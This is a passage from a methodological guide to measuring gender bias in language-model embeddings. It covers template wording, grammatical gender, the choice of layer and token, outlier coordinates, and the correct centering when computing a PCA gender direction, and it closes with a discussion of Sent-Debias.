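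To compare two prompts, Gao and Kreiss added up the absolute changes in the three pronoun probabilities and halved the sum. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other pronouns. It averaged about 0.5 for most of the models. Gao and Kreiss interpret this to mean that the pronoun changed in roughly half of cases, though strictly it means about half the probability moved. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Prompts that looked more like bias tests made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores shifted significantly and sometimes reversed.

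The models may be reproducing a difference between text about gender bias and other text in their training data. This explanation is simpler than assuming that the models recognize a test, and the researchers do not conclude that they do. It gives template writers a reason to avoid templates that discuss gender. "My mother is a nurse" states a gender without discussing it, but a long series of such sentences still doesn't look much like ordinary writing.

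A test's wording can affect the exact size of a measured bias more than its overall direction. *SPAGBias* (2026) measures whether models associate particular kinds of places with women or men, using five wordings of its prompt. Of the models tested, GPT-4's answers changed least between wordings and those of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed most. When the researchers pooled the answers from all five wordings, five of the six models still showed significant bias for over 75% of places.

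### Languages with grammatical gender

In English, a gender swap can leave the occupation word unchanged. In Spanish, "the good nurse" is "la buena enfermera" for a woman and "el buen enfermero" for a man, so the article, adjective and noun all change. Subtracting one noun's vector from the other then no longer isolates the effect of context, because the nouns themselves differ. Spanish also assigns grammatical gender to objects that have no social gender, such as the feminine "mesa" (table).

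Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, separated the two kinds of gender in static vectors for Spanish and French. They found one direction, d, by running PCA on pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man). They found a grammatical direction, h, by training a classifier on about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns, most of which have no partner of the other gender. The cosine between d and h was 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees, so the directions overlap but are far from identical. To remove the overlap, the researchers subtracted the part of d that lies along h:

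s = d − (d · h)h

Most Spanish words for objects fell near zero on the remaining direction, s. The feminine and masculine forms of occupations fell on opposite sides of zero, as they should, since "enfermera" means a female nurse. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured bias as asymmetry between the two forms. If "abogada" (female lawyer) lies further from zero than "abogado" (male lawyer), the masculine form is closer to neutral. They found this pattern for Spanish occupations in general.

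Bartl and colleagues transferred their English templates directly into German, matching each profession to the person's gender, as in "Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau" (my mother, the firefighter). To calculate their score, they divided the probability BERT assigns to a person word when the profession is visible by its probability when the profession is hidden, then took the natural logarithm. A positive score means that the profession makes the person word more likely.

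| Professions | English, female terms | English, male terms | German, female terms | German, male terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly male | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores change with the type of job, but the German ones barely do. A German job title such as "Feuerwehrfrau" (female firefighter) already shows that the person is a woman, so the model can predict a female term whatever the job. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the German scores do not capture social bias.

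In some Spanish sentences, swapping the gender changes only the pronoun, as in "Ella es dentista" (she is a dentist) and "Él es dentista", where the occupation takes no article. Using only such sentences limits the list to occupations with a single form, which excludes "enfermera" and "abogada". Translating a finished set of sentences can also remove gender marking that the test depends on. When *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) translated 44 French sentence pairs into English and German, the feminine "hôtesses de l'air" became the gender-neutral "flight attendants".

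### Singular "they" and other pronouns

Swapping "she" and "he" gives a direction that runs between female and male, with no separate place for anyone else. We therefore cannot tell from a score near zero whether a word is equally associated with women and men, has nothing to do with people, or is associated with people who are neither women nor men.

Shan and colleagues used a wider set of swaps. They wrote the same sentences with 11 groups of pronouns, including "she", "he", singular "they" and newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". They then tested 22 models on tasks that included continuing a text with the right pronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 75% of cases on average, and GPT-2 in 22%. When the prompt did not specify a gender, none of the models produced any of the newer pronouns.

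Adding "they" to a template can change the verb as well as the pronoun, as when "She is a nurse" becomes "They are a nurse". Past-tense templates such as "[PRONOUN] worked as a nurse" avoid this. "They" also usually refers to several people, so its vector may differ from those of "she" and "he" in number as well as gender. Newer pronouns such as "xe" are rare, and a model may split them into several tokens.

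PCA can include a third term, since the formal version of the 2016 method allows sets of more than two words. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* notes that later researchers have used such sets. With "she", "he" and "they", the deviations of the three vectors from their mean can vary in two directions. One might separate "she" from "he", and the other "they" from both. The second direction would be hard to interpret without further controls, because it could reflect the plural as much as gender.

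## Choosing which vector to read from the model

Each sentence pair has many vectors to compare, and the researcher's choice among them can decide the result. If every word in "The nurse said that she was tired" is a single token, a twelve-layer model computes 13 vectors for each of the seven words, or 91 in all, and the version with "he" adds another 91.

### Why a later pronoun has no effect in GPT-style models

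In each layer, a step called attention updates a token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. A BERT-style model can give weight to any token in the sentence, while a GPT-style model sets the weights of all later tokens to zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the "she" and "he" versions through both kinds of model and compares the vectors for "nurse". Before the first layer, "nurse" has the same vector in both versions. In the BERT-style model, the first layer mixes in information from "she" in one version and "he" in the other, so the vectors separate. In the GPT-style model, the first layer can use only "The" and "nurse" to compute the vector for "nurse", so the result is the same in both versions. Each later layer also receives identical vectors for these two words, so the vectors for "nurse" remain identical through the last layer. *Repetition Improves Language Model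 Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) describes the vectors of shared openings as "identical by construction".

This zero would appear whatever the model had learned, so it is not evidence that the model is unbiased. If half of the frames put the pronoun after the occupation, their zeros also make the average swap effect half of what the other frames show. Rounding errors can leave a tiny difference instead of an exact zero. Scaling difference vectors to length 1 before PCA, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, would turn that error into a full-sized vector of noise, so the researcher should leave such pairs out.

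The vector is still useful for the average score. No stated gender has affected it, so its projection score reflects only what the model associates with "The nurse".

### Putting the gender before the measured word

The simplest remedy is to state the gender first, as in "She is a nurse". The swap effect on "nurse" then measures how much the stated gender affects the occupation's vector. However, the vector for "She" cannot be used to measure how an occupation affects a gendered word, because the occupation comes after it.

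Making the gendered word the first token is also risky. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, a more recent open model, the first token's vector is nearly the same for any input from layer 7 onwards. "She" and "He" at the start of a sentence would therefore have almost identical vectors. An opening such as "Last year we learned that" moves the pronoun out of the first position.

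Another remedy is to repeat the measured word, as in "The nurse said that she was tired. The nurse". The second "nurse" follows the pronoun, so its vector can reflect the pronoun's gender. An and colleagues similarly place first names both before and after the occupation in one of their prompts.

Springer and colleagues use a prompt that asks the model to rewrite a sentence and then includes the same sentence again. They use only the vectors from the second copy. To test whether these vectors reflect later words, they took an original sentence and two others with the same first half. One ended with a paraphrase of the original ending and the other with something different. They compared only the first halves, using vectors from the second copies in Mistral-7B. The first half was usually closer to the original's when the ending was a paraphrase, so the endings had affected the vectors of the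 words before them.

When a sentence is repeated, the vector for "nurse" in the repetition represents the occupation after the text has described a particular nurse and stated that nurse's gender. The vector may also reflect the repetition itself, since ordinary text seldom repeats a whole sentence. A control word such as "visitor" is useful here too.

The researcher can also leave the sentence unchanged and read the vector of a later token, such as "tired". That vector can contain information from both "nurse" and "she", so the difference between the gender-swapped sentences may come almost entirely from the pronoun. It is better to leave out the pronoun and compare how different occupations affect the vector of the same neutral word.

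Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, used this design to study pleasantness. They wrote 4,096 descriptions, each combining one term from each of 12 opposing pairs, such as "affluent" and "destitute". Each description ended with "person", so that the vector for "person" could reflect all the terms even in a GPT-style model. They compared the vectors for "person" in the 2,048 descriptions containing one term with those in the 2,048 containing its opposite. With occupations, this design would measure how "nurse" changes the vector for "person", not the gender association of "nurse" itself.

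### Which layer

The swap effect on an occupation is always zero in the starting vectors, because context has not yet affected them. Vectors from higher layers contain more information about the context but often less about the word itself. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on vectors from every layer of 25 models to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, the accuracy of their linear classifiers started at 80% to 100% and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT-style models. Accuracy on grammatical features such as tense stayed near 90% to 100% in every layer. The two tasks aren't entirely comparable, because there are far more base forms than tenses to choose from.

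In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested more directly whether a vector reflects the word or its context. They took words that people had rated for pleasantness and put each in four kinds of sentence. One was neutral ("This is" followed by the word), one was chosen at random from Reddit, one stated a degree of pleasantness that matched the word's rating, and one stated a degree that clashed with it. They then correlated the pleasantness measured from the words' vectors with the human ratings. In layer 8 of GPT-2, context made little difference, as the correlations for the neutral, random and clashing sentences were within 0.01 of one another, but they diverged in higher layers.

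| Sentence around the word | Correlation with human ratings, layer 11 | Correlation with human ratings, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Neutral | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Clashing | 0.55 | 0.14 |

The sharp fall in layer 12 may occur because GPT-2 uses its top-layer vectors to predict the next word. The vector at "nurse" may therefore contain more information about the word that follows than about the meaning of "nurse".

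These results support using a middle layer for the average score in GPT-2, but not as a general rule. In RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, the kind of sentence affected the correlations from the first layer. Because the swap effect depends on context, it may also be largest in a layer other than the one that best represents the word. Reporting every layer shows these differences and prevents a researcher from selecting the layer with the most striking result.

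### Words that span several tokens

A model may split "hairdresser" into "hair" and "dresser". In a GPT-style model, the vector for "hair" is then the same as it would be in "hair loss", because "dresser" comes later. The vector for the last piece can reflect the whole word, so Li and Subramani use that one.

Wolfe and Caliskan compared four ways to represent a word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens: the first token's vector, the last token's vector, the average of all the token vectors, and the largest value in each coordinate. The last token matched human ratings better than the average did. The best correlation with those ratings for multi-token words was 0.46, in layer 8, while single-token words reached 0.70 in the starting vectors. Some of this gap may be due to word frequency, which the experiment didn't control for.

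If several job titles end in the same piece, such as "ist", their last-piece vectors may be similar because of spelling. Averaging the vectors of all the pieces reduces this problem but includes early pieces, whose vectors don't reflect the full word. Since both methods have flaws, it helps to check whether a result holds when only single-token occupations are included.

### One word or the whole sentence

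Some studies use a vector for the whole sentence. BERT adds a classification token to the start of every input, and researchers often treat its vector as a summary of the sentence. In a GPT-style model, the first token's vector cannot include information from later tokens, so researchers use the last token's vector instead. A third option is to average the vectors of all the tokens.

All of these vectors can include the gendered word's direct contribution, so they are poor measures of an occupation's association with gender. Suppose "She" has a projection score of 0.80 and "He" has −0.80, and the other three words have the same vectors in "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse". The sentence averages then differ by 1.60 ÷ 4 = 0.40, even though the swap effect on "nurse" is zero.

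The last token's vector is also sensitive to small changes at the end of the sentence. Springer and colleagues tested whether vectors from Mistral-7B could be used to identify which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. The last token's vector worked well until they added one random token to the end of each sentence, and then it worked poorly. Averages over the second copy of a repeated sentence still worked well after this change. In a gender template, even adding a full stop changes which token is last.

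### One sentence or thousands

Averaging a word's vectors over many sentences reduces the influence of any one sentence, but it also hides how much the score varies between them. Katsarou, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Shanahan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Contextualized Embeddings*, kept the individual scores. They read vectors from the last encoder layer of T5, whose encoder can use the words on both sides of a given word. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" in 149 sentences and averaged the differences to get a gender direction. They then placed nine words, mostly occupations, in the same sentences and reported the full spread of each word's projection scores.

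To check that the gender direction was stable, they measured the angle between the vectors for "she" and "he" in each sentence. In the largest version of T5, the angle averaged 0.68 radians (39 degrees), with a standard deviation of 0.04. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the angle between two vectors can stay constant while the direction of their difference changes, as with two clock hands that turn together. Cosines between the 149 difference vectors would be a better test.

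A vector taken from a single plain sentence can sometimes work as well as one pooled from many natural sentences. Wolfe and Caliskan took each word's vector from the sentence "This is [word]" and used these vectors to predict human ratings of word similarity. They reached a correlation of 0.50 on one standard test, compared with a previous best of 0.45 for GPT-2 from a method that pooled many contexts. They also removed two principal components from the vectors, so the choice of sentence may not account for the whole improvement.

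### How a few coordinates can dominate

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding a third coordinate of 10 to both gives (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and the cosine rises to 100/101, or about 0.99. The added coordinate does not distinguish the two vectors, but it makes them appear almost identical. Contextual embeddings often have a shared offset like this. Ethayarajh corrected for it by subtracting a baseline calculated from random words in the same layer.

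Timkey and van Schijndel found that the offset lies mostly in a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine between random tokens. They then removed the largest contributors, recomputed the cosines, and calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. Their results for four models with 768 coordinates each included the following:

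| Model and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from one coordinate | Variation explained after removing one coordinate | Variation explained after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT's layer 11, one of the 768 coordinates largely determined which tokens appeared similar. In word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than about 11% to similarity, so Bolukbasi and colleagues did not have this problem to the same degree.

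If the researcher uses raw vectors, subtraction removes any offset they share, so difference vectors and swap effects do not contain it. The average score of a single word still does, and the offset can change the sign of that score, as can the wording of a frame.

A large coordinate that differs between the two vectors does not cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If the third coordinate is 10 in one vector and 14 in the other, the difference is (1, −1, −4), and the third coordinate accounts for 16/18, or 89%, of its squared length. PCA would then mostly find that coordinate, whatever it represents. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these coordinates often respond to full stops and to the first position in the input. The two sentences in a pair should therefore have the same punctuation and the same number of tokens before the measured word.

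### Very large values in current models

Newer models have the same problem, often more severely. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran PCA on middle-layer vectors for ordinary text in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 families. The first component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause was a small number of very large values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates of certain tokens' vectors.

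Shi and colleagues traced these values to a single layer in each model they examined. In that layer, the affected token's values grow to hundreds of times their previous size, and they persist through later layers.

How much this matters for a gender measurement depends on which tokens have the large values. Leaving out the first position reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. This difference fits Li and Subramani's measurements, in which the largest values among the words they studied reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Llama models add a start token to each input, so their large values probably fall on that token and not on a word.

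These figures describe vectors for all kinds of tokens, and differences between gendered pairs may be much less affected. Still, the figures mean that a component that explains 99% of the variance may represent only the size of one coordinate.

The problem can be worst in the middle layers, which would otherwise be a good choice based on GPT-2's pleasantness results. Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of components explained over 90% of the variance in the middle layers, and the number of components needed rose again only near the top. In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the number changed more gradually.

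### Raw or length-normalized vectors

Katsarou and colleagues divide each dot product by the length of the word's vector, while An and colleagues use raw dot products. Dividing keeps longer vectors from getting more extreme scores, but it makes each score depend on the vector's largest coordinates, which determine most of its length. Wolfe and Caliskan found that 8 of GPT-2's 768 coordinates account for more than 80% of the length of its top-layer vectors.

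For example, suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and two words have the vectors (1, 10) and (1, 20). Both words have a raw score of 1. After normalization the scores are about 0.10 and 0.05, so one word appears twice as gendered as the other because of a coordinate unrelated to gender. If the two vectors in a pair have different lengths, normalizing them can also bring back part of a shared offset that subtraction would have removed. Researchers therefore need to examine large coordinates before normalizing.

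### Corrections and what they can destroy

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by comparing the cosines between words with human similarity ratings. Subtracting the mean vector, which removes the shared offset, improved the match in most layers. It did little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest coordinates also vary a great deal. However, subtracting the mean of the occupations under study makes their projection scores average zero, which hides any overall tendency for them to lean male. Using a mean from ordinary text avoids this.

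Standardizing subtracts the mean and then also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It was the most successful correction, with improvements everywhere except in BERT's early layers. However, it makes coordinates containing mostly noise count as much as informative ones. It also changes the angles between vectors, so the researcher has to find the gender direction again.

Dropping the largest coordinates is simpler but discards everything they contain. This loss may be small in some models. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, and removing those that dominated the cosines had almost no effect on the models' predictions. In BERT, the coordinates' influence on the cosines matched their effect on predictions more closely, so dropping the largest ones may remove more that the model uses.

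The researcher can also remove the top principal components, which need not line up with single coordinates. Wolfe and Caliskan removed eight from GPT-2's top layer, and the correlation with pleasantness ratings in neutral sentences rose from 0.32 to 0.76. The vectors therefore already contained the information, but the largest components had obscured it. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven components with less success, and the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa still agreed poorly with human similarity ratings.

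The components that Wolfe and Caliskan removed from a word's vector predicted whether the next word was a noun slightly better than the rest of the vector did. These components could also carry information about gender, which a model needs to choose between "her" and "his" as the next word. After the components were removed, eight of ten association tests showed stronger stereotypes, but the size of some effects depended on how many components were removed. A study that uses this correction should therefore report results for several numbers of removed components.

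The text used to calculate the components also matters. If the researcher uses gender-swapped sentences, one of the largest components may represent gender, and removing it would remove the differences the researcher is trying to measure.

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid these corrections. They argue that large coordinates prevent a general method based on PCA, so they train a linear classifier to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones and use the direction it learns. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open GPT-style model, scores on this direction correlated at 0.81 with human ratings, compared with 0.56 for a cosine-based method. This is good evidence against uncorrected cosines, but it doesn't test PCA on matched pairs, where subtraction removes the shared offset. A gender classifier would also need testing on new words, because a linear classifier in 2,000 dimensions can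 nearly always separate 50 words, even if they are labeled at random.

### Access to hidden vectors

All of these choices require access to a model's internal vectors, so the researcher needs a model with open weights, meaning one whose parameters they can download and run. Companies with closed models typically return only text and sometimes token probabilities. An and colleagues chose their four models partly because the weights are open.

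Some companies sell an embedding service, which returns one vector for a whole text. This vector often comes from a separate model built for tasks such as search, so results for it may not apply to the company's chatbot. The service returns only the final vector, with the tokens already combined, so the researcher can't choose a layer or get separate vectors for "nurse" and "she".

Researchers can still measure gender associations in the text a closed model generates. Katsarou and colleagues describe an earlier method by Dhamala and colleagues, which looks up each word of the generated text in word2vec and projects its vector onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". The score depends on the associations in word2vec as well as on the words the model generates, and it does not measure the model's own vectors.

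## Computing the gender direction

Computing the gender direction from the vectors for gendered terms takes only a few lines of code, but it is easy to subtract the wrong mean. The resulting direction can then be almost at right angles to gender and still have a high explained variance.

### The calculation

The calculation starts from n pairs of gendered terms, with every vector coming from the same layer of the same model.

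1. Collect a female vector fᵢ and a male vector mᵢ for each pair i. If a pair appears in several frames, average its vectors over the frames.
2. Find the midpoint of each pair, μᵢ = (fᵢ + mᵢ)/2, and subtract it from both vectors.
3. Stack the 2n results as the rows of a matrix X. Ten pairs in a model with 768 coordinates give 20 rows and 768 columns.
4. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorization that writes X as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. Each has a singular value σ, whose square is the sum of the squared projections of the rows onto that direction. The column with the largest singular value is the gender direction g.
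5. Calculate the explained variance of each component, σₖ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …), and compare it with the values for random word pairs.
6. Fix the sign. If the average of (fᵢ − mᵢ) · g is negative, replace g with −g, so that positive means female.
7. Test g on gendered words that played no part in the earlier steps. In each held-out pair, the female word should have the higher projection score.

The formal version of the 2016 algorithm by Bolukbasi and colleagues takes the SVD of a different matrix:

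C = Σᵢ Σ_w (w − μᵢ)ᵀ(w − μᵢ) / |Dᵢ|

Here w runs over the words in the set Dᵢ, μᵢ is the mean of their vectors, and |Dᵢ| is the number of words in the set. For pairs, C equals XᵀX/2, so C and X give the same directions. The singular values of C are σₖ²/2, which already include the square, so step 5 needs no further squaring.

Principal component analysis weights each difference vector by its squared length, so a vector twice as long as another counts four times as much. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave their pairs equal weight by scaling each difference to length 1. The Responsibly toolkit scales the word vectors but not their differences, so pairs that are further apart have more influence.

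### How centering can remove gender

Suppose that vectors have only two coordinates, with gender on the first and some other property on the second. Three pairs have these female-minus-male differences:

(2.0, 0.5), (2.2, −0.5), (1.8, 0.0)

All three have similar first coordinates but different second coordinates. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 12.08, and those of the second add up to 0.50. Without centering, the first component is (1.00, −0.01), which is less than 1° from the gender axis and explains 96% of the variance.

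Standard PCA software, such as the version in the Python library scikit-learn, subtracts the mean of the rows before doing anything else. The mean of the three differences is (2.0, 0.0), which leaves:

(0.0, 0.5), (0.2, −0.5), (−0.2, 0.0)

Now the squares add up to 0.08 on the gender axis and 0.50 on the other. The first component becomes (0.22, −0.98), which is about 77° from the gender axis and explains 90% of the variance.

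Subtracting the mean from the difference vectors before PCA removes the gender component they share. PCA then finds the direction along which the differences vary most, which for real word pairs could reflect age, formality or word frequency.

The total can be split into a shared part and a remainder. If d̄ is the mean of the n differences dᵢ, then

Σ |dᵢ|² = n|d̄|² + Σ |dᵢ − d̄|²

In the example, the total is 12.58 = 12.00 + 0.58. Centering removes the 12.00, which is 95% of the total, so the 90% is a share of the remaining 5%. Assuming that the difference vectors average zero makes no sense, because then there would be no consistent difference between the female and male terms.

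The error does show up when the researcher projects the pairs onto the supposed gender direction. The female-minus-male scores are −0.05, 0.97 and 0.40, so the female term in the first pair scores as slightly more male than its partner. On the uncentered direction, the scores are 2.00, 2.20 and 1.80.

### Which mean to subtract

Subtracting each pair's midpoint avoids the problem. The female vector becomes dᵢ/2 and the male vector becomes −dᵢ/2, so the rows of X already have a mean of zero and centering by PCA software does not change them. The sum of squares along any direction is exactly half that of the uncentered differences, so both methods give the same components and the same proportions of explained variance.

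*EasySteer* (2025), a toolkit for adjusting the behavior of language models, offers both calculations. Its "Center PCA" option uses midpoints, and its "Diff PCA" option applies PCA to the differences. The two options are equivalent unless Diff PCA subtracts the mean of the differences first, in which case they can give very different directions.

Mixing the order of subtraction also helps. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference vector by +1 or −1 at random before PCA. If about half the differences run from male to female and half the other way, their gender components largely cancel in the mean, so centering removes little of the gender signal. Reversing the second difference in the example changes the mean from (2.0, 0.0) to about (0.5, 0.3). After centering, the first component is 3° from the gender axis.

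This protection is unreliable when there are few pairs. Three random signs all agree one time in four, and the original problem then returns. With ten pairs, the signs all agree only one time in 512. Using midpoints always prevents the problem, regardless of the number of pairs.

A researcher may also apply PCA to the word vectors themselves. The result then depends on where each pair lies as well as how its members differ. Suppose the midpoints of the three pairs are (0, 3), (0, −1) and (0, −2), so the pairs differ greatly in the second property.

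| What the researcher subtracts | First component | Explained variance | Angle from gender axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, from the differences | (1.00, −0.01) | 96% | under 1° |
| Each pair's midpoint, from its two word vectors | (1.00, −0.01) | 96% | under 1° |
| The mean difference, from the differences | (0.22, −0.98) | 90% | 77° |
| One overall mean, from all six word vectors | (0.00, 1.00) | 82% | 90° |
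| Each gender's own mean, from that gender's word vectors | (0.00, 1.00) | over 99% | 90° |

Subtracting one overall mean from all the vectors leaves gender as the second component, with 18% of the variance. Subtracting the female mean from the female vectors and the male mean from the male vectors instead centers both groups on the same point, which removes the consistent difference between them from every component.

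### Sent-Debias

The choice between midpoints and each gender's own mean arises in Sent-Debias, a method for removing bias from sentence vectors. Liang, Li and colleagues developed it in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) by extending the 2016 procedure from words to sentences. They assumed that all sentences share a single gender subspace and argued that finding it requires sentences as varied as possible.

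The sentences came from five sources: Wikipedia articles, written movie reviews, Reddit discussions, dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and spoken video reviews. Average sentence length ranged from 8 words in the dialogue to 24 in Wikipedia. Each sentence that contained a word from one of the 2016 study's ten word pairs served as a template for both words in that pair.

The researchers then computed one vector for each sentence. For BERT, they used an output based on the classification token, and for ELMo, they summed the layers and averaged over the words. The resulting direction therefore describes how a gendered word changes a sentence vector, and it may differ from one computed from the vectors for "woman" and "man".

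In the paper's text, Rⱼ is the set of all sentence vectors for gender j, μⱼ is the mean of that set, and the subspace V consists of the first k principal components:

V = PCAₖ (all vectors w − μⱼ, for every w in Rⱼ and every j)

Read literally, this formula subtracts each gender's own mean, which removes the average difference between genders that the method is meant to find. The paper's step-by-step algorithm instead subtracts μᵢ, which the paper never defines. Elsewhere, i numbers the matched sentences. If i has the same meaning here, μᵢ is the midpoint of a pair, as in the 2016 method.

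Anyone reusing the method should therefore check which subtraction the released code, *sent_debias* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020), performs. The code requires scikit-learn, but that library's automatic centering cannot correct the wrong choice, because the vectors as a whole already average zero after either subtraction.

To remove bias from a sentence vector h, Sent-Debias applies the neutralizing step of the 2016 method to the whole subspace:

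ĥ = h − Σⱼ (h · vⱼ) vⱼ, summed over the k components vⱼ

Liang and colleagues left out the equalizing step because nobody can list all the sentence pairs that would need it. They also applied the subtraction to every sentence, including ones like "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning. They acknowledge that this could harm performance on tasks with many such sentences.

They measured the result with six association tests, which compare how close sentences about careers, mathematics or science are to sentences with male terms and to sentences with female terms. An effect size of 0 means no measured bias. The averages below use absolute effect sizes. Three of the models had extra training on a particular task.

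| Model | Tests closer to 0 afterwards | Average effect before | Average effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| BERT trained on movie reviews | 3 of 6 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERT trained on judging grammar | 2 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| BERT trained on matching questions with answers | 4 of 6 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| ELMo | 4 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The correction moved 18 of the 30 effects closer to zero, a modest success. It also reversed one of BERT's weak associations and made it stronger, increasing the effect's size from 0.11 to 0.44. We can't tell from these results which mean the researchers subtracted, because removing any large component from the vectors could also change the scores.

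Sent-Debias, which uses natural sentences, lowered BERT's average effect to 0.256, somewhat better than the 0.298 achieved with simple templates such as "This is [word]". Correcting BERT's word vectors individually and then averaging them raised the average effect to 0.861.

Liang and colleagues also varied the number and source of their templates. They divided 13,750 Wikipedia templates into five equal parts and tried every combination of parts. In a second experiment, they fixed the number at 1,080 and drew the templates from one to four sources. More templates and more sources both tended to reduce the measured bias. Larger sets also made the results more consistent. This is useful for measurement too, because the gender direction should not depend on which sentences were sampled.

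The correction slightly lowered most scores. BERT's score fell from 92.7 to 89.1 on movie reviews, from 57.6 to 55.4 on grammar and from 91.3 to 90.6 on questions. ELMo's score rose from 89.6 to 90.0 on movie reviews and fell from 39.1 to 37.1 on grammar.

### Judging the explained variance

An and colleagues used nine pairs. If the variance were spread evenly across nine components, each would explain 11% of it. With nine random directions in 768 dimensions, the first component would explain about 13%, because some directions would be slightly more alike than others by chance.

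A first component that explains 40% of the variance is far above that level, but random directions are too easy a comparison for contextual embeddings. If a few coordinates have very large values, the differences between unrelated words may also lie mostly along one direction. The baseline should therefore use real words from the same model.

To build a baseline, the researcher can choose nine pairs of gender-neutral words, such as "neighbor" and "colleague", and put them in the same frames as the gendered terms. The words should be about as frequent as the gendered terms and have the same number of tokens. Running steps 1 to 5 on 1,000 different selections gives a range for the share of variance that the first component explains. A gender component that explains 45% is persuasive if 95% of the selections fall below 20%, but not if a typical selection reaches 40%.

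Responsibly uses a fixed limit instead and stops with an error if the first component explains less than 50% of the variance. This catches some bad word lists, but the meaning of 50% depends on the model and the number of pairs. With only two pairs, the first component always explains at least half of the variance.

The baseline must also have the same number of distinct difference vectors as the gendered data. In a GPT-style model, 800 sentence pairs that all begin with the gendered term may yield only ten. Their explained variance looks very high compared with that of 800 unrelated word pairs, whose differences can spread over hundreds of dimensions. The correct baseline is ten random pairs, each repeated 80 times.

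The first component can explain nearly all the variance even when the female terms do not all lie on the same side. For example, two pairs with the differences (2, 0) and (−2, 0) have a first component that explains 100% of the variance, although the female term is on the right in one pair and on the left in the other. With midpoint centering, d and −d give the same principal components, so the explained variance does not show whether the pairs point the same way. The researcher should also report how many of the products (fᵢ − mᵢ) · g are positive.

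### Keeping more than one component

The second component usually describes how the pairs differ from one another. In the three-pair example, its female-minus-male scores are 0.52, −0.48 and 0.02. These average almost zero, so the component does not separate female from male terms, and a researcher measuring gender should leave it out.

A second component deserves attention if it exceeds the random baseline, keeps nearly the same direction when the researcher leaves out some pairs, and helps classify held-out words. It also matters if the first two components explain similar shares of the variance, such as 30% and 28%, because a small change to the word list can then rotate both directions within the plane they span. The plane is more stable than either direction, but describing a word's position in it takes two numbers.

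Most studies keep only one gender direction. According to the documentation of *bias_direction*, a module in the open-source language-processing library AllenNLP, using more than one direction for a concept is uncommon. A single direction is convenient because it gives each word one signed score. The length of a word's projection onto a two-dimensional subspace has no sign, so it cannot show whether "nurse" leans female or male.

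Some evidence suggests that a single line between female and male is too simple. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained a small LSTM, an older type of left-to-right model, on English Wikipedia and used classifiers to find gender in its starting vectors for the words in 82 pairs. After three or four passes through the training text, a classifier using one coordinate labeled about 90% of the words correctly, compared with about 93% using all coordinates.

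That coordinate mainly separated female words from everything else, while the remaining coordinates mainly did the same for male words. A direction based on "woman" minus "man" combines the two distinctions. Along it, losing a male association is indistinguishable from gaining a female one, since both move a word towards the female end. The finding comes from one small model, so a second direction is worth checking for in other models but may not exist there.

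Comparing more than two groups also requires more than one direction. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts in models, describes a method that averages the vectors for each group, stacks the differences between the averages, and applies SVD. Variation within a group affects the result only through the averages, so it cannot produce a large component of its own.

### PCA, the mean difference and linear classifiers

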